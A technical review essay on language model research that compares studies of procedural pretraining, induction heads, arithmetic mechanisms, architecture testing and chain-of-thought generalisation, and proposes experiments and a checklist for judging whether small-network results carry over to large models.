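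Training on brackets raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 0.8 points at 500 million parameters, 1.4 at 1 billion and 1.3 at 3 billion. Training on extra text instead changed the score by −0.2, 0.4 and 0.2 points at the same sizes. The gain from brackets varied with the text mixture. On one of the four mixtures, it was close to zero or negative at the two larger sizes. In another mixture, raising the share of mathematics from 1.3 to 17 percent barely changed the gain, but removing all web text reduced it from 1.9 to 0.2 points.

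The benefit also persisted with longer training. On one mixture, a 3-billion-parameter model with bracket training scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens of text, while the model without it scored 62.0 after 84 billion. The average gain for a 7-billion-parameter model was 0.6 points in a run of 75.5 billion tokens.

Earlier researchers suggested that brackets help because they teach a model about nested structure, which it can then apply to grammar. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested this with BLiMP, which measures how often a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Brackets improved the average score in 9 of 12 combinations of model size and text mixture, but only one gain exceeded the variation between checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). Scores fluctuated so much that in half of the combinations, whether brackets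 appeared to help depended on whether the estimate used the last checkpoint or the average over six. The two estimates differed by 1.5 points on average, so the BLiMP gains of 1.4 and 2.3 points that Jiang and colleagues reported are hard to interpret.

Yamaguchi and colleagues instead attribute the benefit to long-range retrieval, which means finding and reusing something from much earlier in the text. They had models predict passages in which a list of nouns appears twice. Training on brackets lowered the loss in all 12 combinations, and 7 of the reductions exceeded the variation between checkpoints. They also compared several procedural tasks in models with 3 billion parameters. Brackets raised the benchmark average by 1.3 points and cellular automata raised it by 1.2, while removing duplicates from a sequence lowered it by 7.2. They argue that the first two tasks require a model to look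 up a particular earlier position, whereas removing duplicates only requires a record of which tokens have already appeared.

This explanation is plausible but has weak points. The retrieval score averages the loss over the whole passage, including words that are not repetitions, so better prediction in general could also improve it. When Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated one 3-billion-parameter comparison with three seeds, the benchmark average rose by 1.7 to 1.9 points with every seed, but the loss on the repeated lists rose slightly with one of them. In Jiang and colleagues' tiny networks, recall improved greatly after training on properly nested brackets but reached at most 19 percent after training on brackets that could cross.

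The result for removing duplicates also conflicts with the finding by Jiang and colleagues that the same task helped models learn web text. The amount of training may explain the difference, since Yamaguchi and colleagues used about a billion procedural tokens and Jiang and colleagues needed only a few million. In the Jiang study, models that had learned to remove duplicates very well did worse on text than those that had learned it moderately well.

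### Comparing the two largest tests

Stern and colleagues and Yamaguchi and colleagues seem to reach opposite conclusions, but their experiments differ in many ways.

| | Yamaguchi and colleagues | Stern and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Budget rule | About 1 billion procedural tokens added to 21–100 billion tokens of text | Mainly 1–10% of a fixed compute budget, with a separate additive test |
| Starting weights | One scheme | Three schemes in the additive test, then the best of them |
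| Main outcome | Average score on ten benchmarks | Loss on web text |
| Learning rate | The same with and without procedural data | Tuned separately for each method |
| Control with extra text | Optimiser reset between phases | Continuous training |
| Model size | 500 million to 7 billion parameters | 179 million to 881 million parameters |
| Seeds | One, except for three in one comparison | Three |

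Some of the findings concern different questions, so they don't conflict. Adding procedural data could improve benchmark scores even if using compute on it instead of on text raises the loss on text. Shinnick and colleagues' results are also compatible with those of Stern and colleagues, who did not test multi-step questions after fine-tuning and accept that procedural data might help with narrower skills.

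However, the budget rule does not resolve the whole disagreement. Yamaguchi and colleagues' control with extra text is close to a compute-matched comparison, because it replaces the brackets with an equal amount of text. The models trained on brackets still scored about 1 point higher. Resetting the optimiser may have lowered the control's score, but the models trained on brackets led by almost as much over models that went straight to the main text and had no reset. The models without a reset trained on about 5 percent fewer tokens in total, which is unlikely to explain a lead that lasted through 100 billion tokens.

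The two studies therefore conflict on benchmarks. Yamaguchi and colleagues found an average gain of 1.4 points with 1 billion parameters and 21 billion tokens of text, while Stern and colleagues found no gain with 881 million parameters and 50 billion tokens. The starting weights are an obvious possible cause, since Yamaguchi and colleagues used only one scheme for setting them, and a poor scheme can make procedural data appear to help. The studies also used different optimisers, benchmarks and amounts of procedural data, and no experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

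Stern and colleagues showed that the perplexity gain from automata at 400 million parameters depends on the starting weights. They did not repeat Lee and colleagues' experiment at 3 billion parameters, where the gain was about 6 percent. That experiment would be worth repeating with better starting weights to see whether they remove the gain there too.

Researchers also disagree about which layers account for most of the benefit. Lee and colleagues found that it was the attention layers. Jiang and colleagues found the same for pure code, but on ordinary text, models that kept only the pretrained MLPs did best. These models needed 42 percent of the web text to match the comparison model, versus 55 percent for models that kept all the pretrained layers. The two studies used different procedural data, and neither shows what the layers had learned.

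### An early phase or a steady mixture

Shinnick and colleagues argue that models should train on procedural data first. They inserted a block of stack training at one of five points in language training: the start, a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, or the end. The block at the start gave the largest average gain on multi-step questions, later blocks gave smaller gains, and the block at the end gave none. With its learning rate unchanged, the block at the end reduced the MuSiQue score to 23.6, compared with 38.1 for a model trained only on text. With the best learning rate they tried, the score was 37.9.

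Stern and colleagues suggest spreading the procedural data throughout training instead. In their experiment, models that saw procedural data only in an early phase began to lose their ability to predict it as soon as they started training on text. When 5 percent of every batch was procedural, the models kept improving on the procedural data throughout. The steady mixture also gave a lower loss on text than the early phase, but the difference was not significant for every kind of data, and they did not tune the learning rates for these runs.

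Neither group tested the other's schedule. Shinnick and colleagues describe their results as evidence against mixing procedural data with text, but they inserted separate blocks of procedural data rather than mixing the two within each batch. They also measured multi-step question answering, while Stern and colleagues measured loss. When Shinnick and colleagues used three more blocks in addition to the early one, scores rose on two question sets and fell on a third, MuSiQue, so repeated exposure is not clearly harmful.

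It is also unclear how much the models in Stern and colleagues' experiment forgot. Fine-tuning experiments by Jain and by Luo showed that a network can stop giving the right outputs long before it loses the underlying ability. Stern and colleagues point out that loss also rose on code, whose tokens often appear in ordinary text, so the model can't simply have stopped expecting unfamiliar symbols. But a model may also become less likely to continue a passage as code without forgetting how code works. Briefly retraining the model on the procedural data and comparing it with one that had never trained on that data would help distinguish these cases.

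Early training on a procedural task can also have lasting effects even if the model later forgets the task. In Shinnick and colleagues' experiments, models with early stack training did better on the questions at every checkpoint tested, over billions of tokens of text. The stack task may have changed what those models learned from the text. If so, their later ability to solve stack problems would be a poor measure of the benefit.

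### An experiment that could settle the disagreement

A good starting point would be Yamaguchi and colleagues' model with 1 billion parameters and the text mixture called Marin. Brackets raised its benchmark average by 2.0 points, and it is close in size to Stern and colleagues' largest model. Every run would get the same total compute and tuned learning rates, but 5 percent of the compute would go to one of six treatments:

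- more text, with no break in training
- more text, followed by an optimiser reset
- brackets at the start
- shuffled brackets at the start
- brackets at the start, with the resulting weights shuffled before training on text
- brackets in every batch

With two schemes for the starting weights and three seeds, this makes 36 runs. Yamaguchi and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter models took about 1,136 GPU-hours each, so 36 runs a third of that size would take roughly 14,000 GPU-hours, not counting tuning.

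The experimenter would measure loss on text, average benchmark scores over several late checkpoints, and test multi-step questions after fine-tuning. The retrieval score should cover only the repeated words. If poor starting weights caused the earlier gains, training on brackets should help under one initialization scheme and not the other. If the sizes of the pretrained weights matter most, shuffled weights should work as well as intact ones. If the retrieval explanation is right, brackets should improve both retrieval and the benchmarks under both schemes, while shuffled brackets should improve neither. Comparing brackets at the start with brackets in every batch, on the same multi-step questions, would also settle which timing works better for this model and task.

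## Judging what a small-network result says about a large model

The studies of procedural pretraining tested language models directly, but many of the earlier results come from small networks that learned only one or a few tasks. How far such a result applies to a large model depends on the specific claim.

### Four claims of increasing strength

The weakest claim is that something can happen. Varma and colleagues' ungrokking experiments, for example, show that a network can lose a rule even if no new example contradicts it. One carefully controlled experiment is enough to support such a claim if others can reproduce it. But such an experiment doesn't show how often the same thing happens in larger models.

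A small network can also disprove a general claim. If someone claims that no network can learn Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task through next-token training, a single network of any size that does so refutes the claim. But the counterexample has to fall within the claim's scope, so a two-layer network that fails to plan ahead does not refute a claim about models with billions of parameters.

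To argue that a mechanism is a candidate explanation for what large models do, researchers need a reason to expect it there and a prediction specific enough to distinguish it from other mechanisms. To show that a large model uses the mechanism, they have to intervene in that model, since correct answers and successful readouts are not enough. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare a readout to working out from the ripples on a pond which word, in block letters, someone has thrown into it. Even if this worked, it would not show that the pond represents the word.

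The strongest claim is that some quantity will have a particular value in a large model. Supporting it requires measurements at several sizes, an error estimate, and a prediction made before the large model is trained. Results from small networks rarely meet this standard. Peng and colleagues compared how much forgetting VO and MLP updates caused, and even the ranking of the two reversed between their small network and Qwen.

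### Induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again, and each word is one token. The head finds the token that followed the earlier "Mrs" and makes "Dursley" more likely to come next. It can search for a token that came after "Mrs" because a head in an earlier layer adds information about the previous token to each token's vector. Researchers first worked out this mechanism in two-layer networks without MLPs, which were simple enough to analyze from their weights.

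Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) asked in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* whether induction heads also explain in-context learning in large models. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text without changing its weights. They measured it by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 as training went from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and induction heads formed in the same period.

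Two changes that happen together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. They altered the architecture so that a head could use the previous token's key as well as the current one, which makes an induction head possible in a single layer. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper ones developed it earlier. When they removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning disappeared. They did not run this removal test on their largest models and described their evidence there as correlational, so induction heads were a good candidate for the cause of in-context learning in large models, but this had not been shown.

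*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested this candidate in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. It measured in-context learning differently, by accuracy on tasks that the model had to pick up from ten examples in the prompt. It compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output encodes the task. Adding that output to a model's computation can make the model perform the task without useful examples.

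Few heads ranked near the top on both measures, but many induction heads also scored fairly high as function vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while keeping the strongest function vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while keeping the strongest induction heads did much more harm, and the difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally.

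Olsson and colleagues' account did better on their own measure, the loss difference. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models. Induction heads therefore exist in large models and help predict text, but they do not explain most of what these models learn from examples in a prompt, which is what many people mean by in-context learning. They may still matter indirectly, because some function vector heads were induction heads earlier in training. Removing induction heads during training would show whether function vector heads depend on them.

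A mechanism can also be present without the model depending on it much. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, trained models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with procedural snippets. A typical snippet was a string of 20 random tokens, written twice. The snippets made induction heads more active but hardly changed benchmark scores. With equal training compute at 1 billion parameters, the best mixture averaged 24.3 percent and ordinary text alone averaged 24.2 percent. On simple tasks such as capitalising a word, the 1-billion-parameter model trained only on ordinary text did best.

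Sabry and Belz also removed the strongest induction heads. This harmed performance most in the models trained only on ordinary text, so training on the snippets had increased induction activity but made the models less dependent on particular heads. Some of the removed heads may also have been function vector heads, and Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this overlap.

The timing of induction heads is even harder to extrapolate from a small network to a large one. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that induction heads form later when contexts are longer, so a small network trained on short sequences is a poor guide to when they will form in a language model.

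### How language models add

The circles that small networks use for modular addition are another candidate mechanism. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for these circles in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They used ordinary sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models' accuracy on these sums ranged from 77 to 98 percent.

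They found that a helix describes the models' vectors for these numbers well. It combines a straight line, along which the numbers increase, with circles on which positions repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle with period 10, for instance, 27 and 37 have the same position because both end in 7.

To check that GPT-J uses the helix, they gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced that number's vector with one calculated from the helix for the right number. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's own vector for the right number and 3.09 for a vector calculated from a polynomial. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect.

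Kantamneni and Tegmark found a similar helix for the sum at the last position before the answer. In GPT-J, a few attention heads move the two numbers to that position, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers. A network using the Pizza algorithm would also start with circles for the two numbers and end with a circle for their sum. Their evidence for a trigonometric representation is therefore much better than their evidence for the Clock in particular.

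Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a very different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, although two of their four models were the same. They argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules. In Llama3-8B, one neuron is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the scores of both 158 and nearby numbers. Other neurons respond to even numbers or to a particular range of first numbers, and the right answer gets the highest score because many neurons raise its score.

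About 200 neurons per layer were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic, and 91 percent of these matched at least one simple rule. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points from a baseline of 95 percent on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. But the rules do not explain the model's mistakes very well. On problems the model got wrong, more of these neurons applied than on problems it got right, and their total support for the right answer was only slightly lower.

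The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to even numbers is a heuristic in one account and a wave with period 2 in the other. A wave with period 100 is high over a broad range of numbers, so it can look like a rule about ranges. Both accounts are incomplete. Kantamneni and Tegmark's fitted waves gave only about 75 percent of the performance of the real neurons, and Nikankin and colleagues counted a neuron as following a rule if the overlap exceeded 60 percent. The remaining dispute is whether the narrow parts combine into a systematic calculation. *Close enough?* (2026) describes another account, in which models have separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds even if they read a three-digit number as one token.

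*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on this question. It tests Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as which month is six months after August. The model calculates 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. A small network trained on this task would add modulo 12, and Llama might be expected to do the same because it represents the months in a circle.

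To show this, they copied part of the model's internal activity from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, and the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction tended to produce 14. Even when the model named the wrong month, copying its activity into an addition problem produced the correct sum 63 percent of the time. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into the right month.

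The same 28 neurons in one MLP helped with months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. They formed groups, and each group calculated the sum on a circle with a particular period, such as 2, 5 or 10. Individually, these neurons resemble Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics, but together they calculate systematically on circles, much like Kantamneni and Tegmark's. This evidence comes from a single model. Feucht and colleagues also had to make the circular signals ten times stronger than normal to steer the answers reliably, so other signals probably contribute.

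Extrapolating from the small networks would therefore have given the right kind of representation for Llama but the wrong periods. A network trained only on addition modulo 12 doesn't need to learn ordinary addition, whereas Llama could already add and also used that ability for calculations with months.

Periodic number vectors alone are weak evidence that a model has learned any algorithm. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), Fu, Zhou and colleagues found strong signals at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text. They also trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, on the same 10 billion tokens. The LSTM had the stronger signal at period 10, but a linear readout recovered a number's last digit from the LSTM's vectors no better than chance. The readout worked well on the transformer.

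This shows that a model can produce periodic signals without having learned modular structure. Fu and colleagues criticise Nanda and colleagues for inferring modular structure from such signals, but Nanda and colleagues also removed individual frequencies and measured the effect, so their conclusion did not depend on the signals alone.

### Choosing an architecture

Researchers also use procedural tasks to decide which network designs are worth an expensive training run. *Zoology* (2023) compared transformers with language models based on gated convolutions, which take less compute than attention. The convolutional models predicted text less well, and 82 percent of the gap came from tokens that a model could predict by recalling earlier text. Yet such models had solved the existing procedural tests of recall perfectly. Those tests did not reveal the difference between the designs because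 they required only one recall, at the end of a sequence, while ordinary text requires many at different positions. A new task with many queries per sequence reproduced the difference.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu used five tasks harder than recall to test Canon layers, which usually mix each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it. Allen-Zhu then trained language models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. Some were transformers, and others used linear attention, which compresses earlier text into a fixed-size memory. Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet are more elaborate designs with a similar memory, and both already mix neighbouring tokens to some extent.

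| Result on the procedural tasks | Result after training on ordinary text |
|---|---|
| Canon layers bring transformers without position information up to the level of those with it | Same |
| Canon layers bring simple linear attention at least up to the level of Mamba2 | Same |
| Mamba2 falls to the level of simple linear attention without its local mixing | Same |
| Canon layers allow standard transformers to follow chains two to four times as long | No clear advantage; all models fail at two steps |
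| Gated DeltaNet does much worse on two tasks without its local mixing | Hardly any effect |

The first three results are good evidence that the procedural tasks can predict large differences between designs. The last two are hard to interpret because changing the random seed alone moved some scores by 4 to 9 percentage points. On two-step questions with three possible answers, every model scored between 30 and 36 percent, which is close to guessing. The sequel's larger training runs are therefore a more useful test, and the predictions largely held there. Even so, these runs give stronger support to predictions about which design is better than to any particular figure, such as a fourfold gain.

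Recall was more informative than Allen-Zhu's criteria would suggest. Transformers did better than the linear designs on the shallow task of finding a birth year stated in a passage, even in passages of 500 tokens or fewer. The deeper task could not distinguish the designs at this model size.

### Whether chain-of-thought reasoning is a mirage

In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) studies this with small language models trained from scratch to transform strings of letters. For example, replacing every letter with the next one in the alphabet turns "ABCD" into "BCDE", and moving the first letter to the end then gives "CDEB". Because the researchers generated all the training data, they could test the models on unfamiliar transformations, string lengths and question formats.

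The models' reasoning broke down when the problems differed from the training data in these ways. The researchers conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning reproduces patterns from training and becomes a "brittle mirage" beyond them.

The experiment shows that a network can write plausible steps without having learned a procedure that applies more widely. The title, however, makes a claim about large language models, for which the evidence is much weaker. The small models trained only on a narrow set of letter problems, whereas a large model has trained on descriptions of many procedures. Developers also train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which can reward them for checking their work or trying another approach.

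This kind of training can affect the ability being studied. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, for example, reinforcement learning on pairs of string functions made a model much better at unfamiliar combinations.

The best reply is that the hypothesis is about how test problems differ from training problems, which can matter for a model of any size. Broad training makes more problems familiar, but it does not guarantee that the model learns a procedure that works on all of them. Wang and colleagues' results support this reply. They trained a pretrained model with reinforcement learning, and it still fell to chance on much deeper proofs, so a lack of pretraining or reinforcement learning cannot explain the failure.

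This reply defends a narrower claim than the one in the title. Millière and Buckner point out that neither errors nor correct answers always show whether a model has an ability. A model that applies the right rule throughout can still get most of its long answers wrong because of occasional slips. Frontier models in late 2026 have also proved theorems that had been open for decades, which is hard to explain if their reasoning only reproduces familiar solutions. The letter experiments are a good reason to test a model on unfamiliar problems, but they do not establish how far a frontier model's reasoning extends.

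A more informative experiment would give a pretrained reasoning model the same letter operations under invented names. Researchers could then fine-tune copies on different numbers of combinations and test each copy on the combinations it had not seen. If accuracy on unseen combinations rose quickly with the number of training combinations, the original failure would mostly reflect narrow training.

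### A checklist for readers

The same few differences between small networks and large models explain many of the failed predictions. A reader can check for them with these questions:

- **How broad was the training data?** A network trained on one task has no other tasks competing for its capacity. Huang and colleagues dealt with this by adding procedural tasks to the ordinary text on which they trained OLMo models.
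- **What did the large model already know?** It may solve a new task with an ability it learned for something else, as Llama does with months.
- **How often did the network train on each example?** Grokking experiments often repeat a small dataset thousands of times, while a language model trains on most of its text once or a few times.
- **How does the model split its input into tokens?** In Fu and colleagues' experiments, networks learned circular number vectors reliably when they added numbers that took several tokens. When each number was one token, the result depended on the optimiser.
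- **Does the result change with size?** A trend across several sizes is much better evidence than one small network and one large one. Induction heads and function vector heads mattered about equally at 70 million parameters but not at 7 billion.
- **What training came after pretraining?** Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can hide an ability, make it more reliable or teach the model to combine it with others.

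Better training settings might also remove the effect. For example, some of the gains from procedural pretraining disappeared when researchers chose better starting weights.

Ungrokking, in which a network returns to memorising when training continues on too few examples, is a good result to try the checklist on. A reader might conclude from it that fine-tuning a language model on a few hundred sums will make the model forget how to add.

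Broad training data does not obviously protect a large model from forgetting. Llama uses the same neurons for sums and dates, but fine-tuning on sums alone does not reward it for keeping its ability with dates. A more serious complication is that the model has already learned a method for addition, and may be able to store a few hundred answers by adjusting that method slightly, without replacing the rule.

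The number of training steps and the strength of weight decay matter most. In Varma and colleagues' account, weight decay causes the return to memorising. In Truong and colleagues' similar experiments, weight decay shrank every weight by about 0.1 percent per step, enough to remove 63 percent of a weight's size in 1,000 steps if nothing else maintained it. Fine-tuning a language model with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a weight decay of 0.1 would shrink the same weight by only about 0.1 percent over those 1,000 steps. Unless something else also pushes weights toward smaller values, a short fine-tuning run would end long before the rule disappeared.

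The critical number of examples can't be carried over to a large model because tokenisation and size differ. The small network read each number as one symbol and first learned a complete table of sums, whereas a language model may read a number as several tokens, and ordinary addition has no complete table. A larger model might also memorise more efficiently. Later training is less of a problem here because the prediction is about the effect of further training.

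Ungrokking may therefore explain some forgetting in language models, but it does not predict how many sums would be too few. To test it, researchers could fine-tune copies of a model on different numbers of sums, for much longer than usual and with several strengths of weight decay. If the explanation is right, a model's accuracy on sums it wasn't fine-tuned on should collapse below some number of training examples, and that number should be about the same for every strength of weight decay. If the damage depends mainly on the learning rate and hardly at all on the number of examples, the random drift that Luo and colleagues found in fine-tuned networks would be a better explanation.
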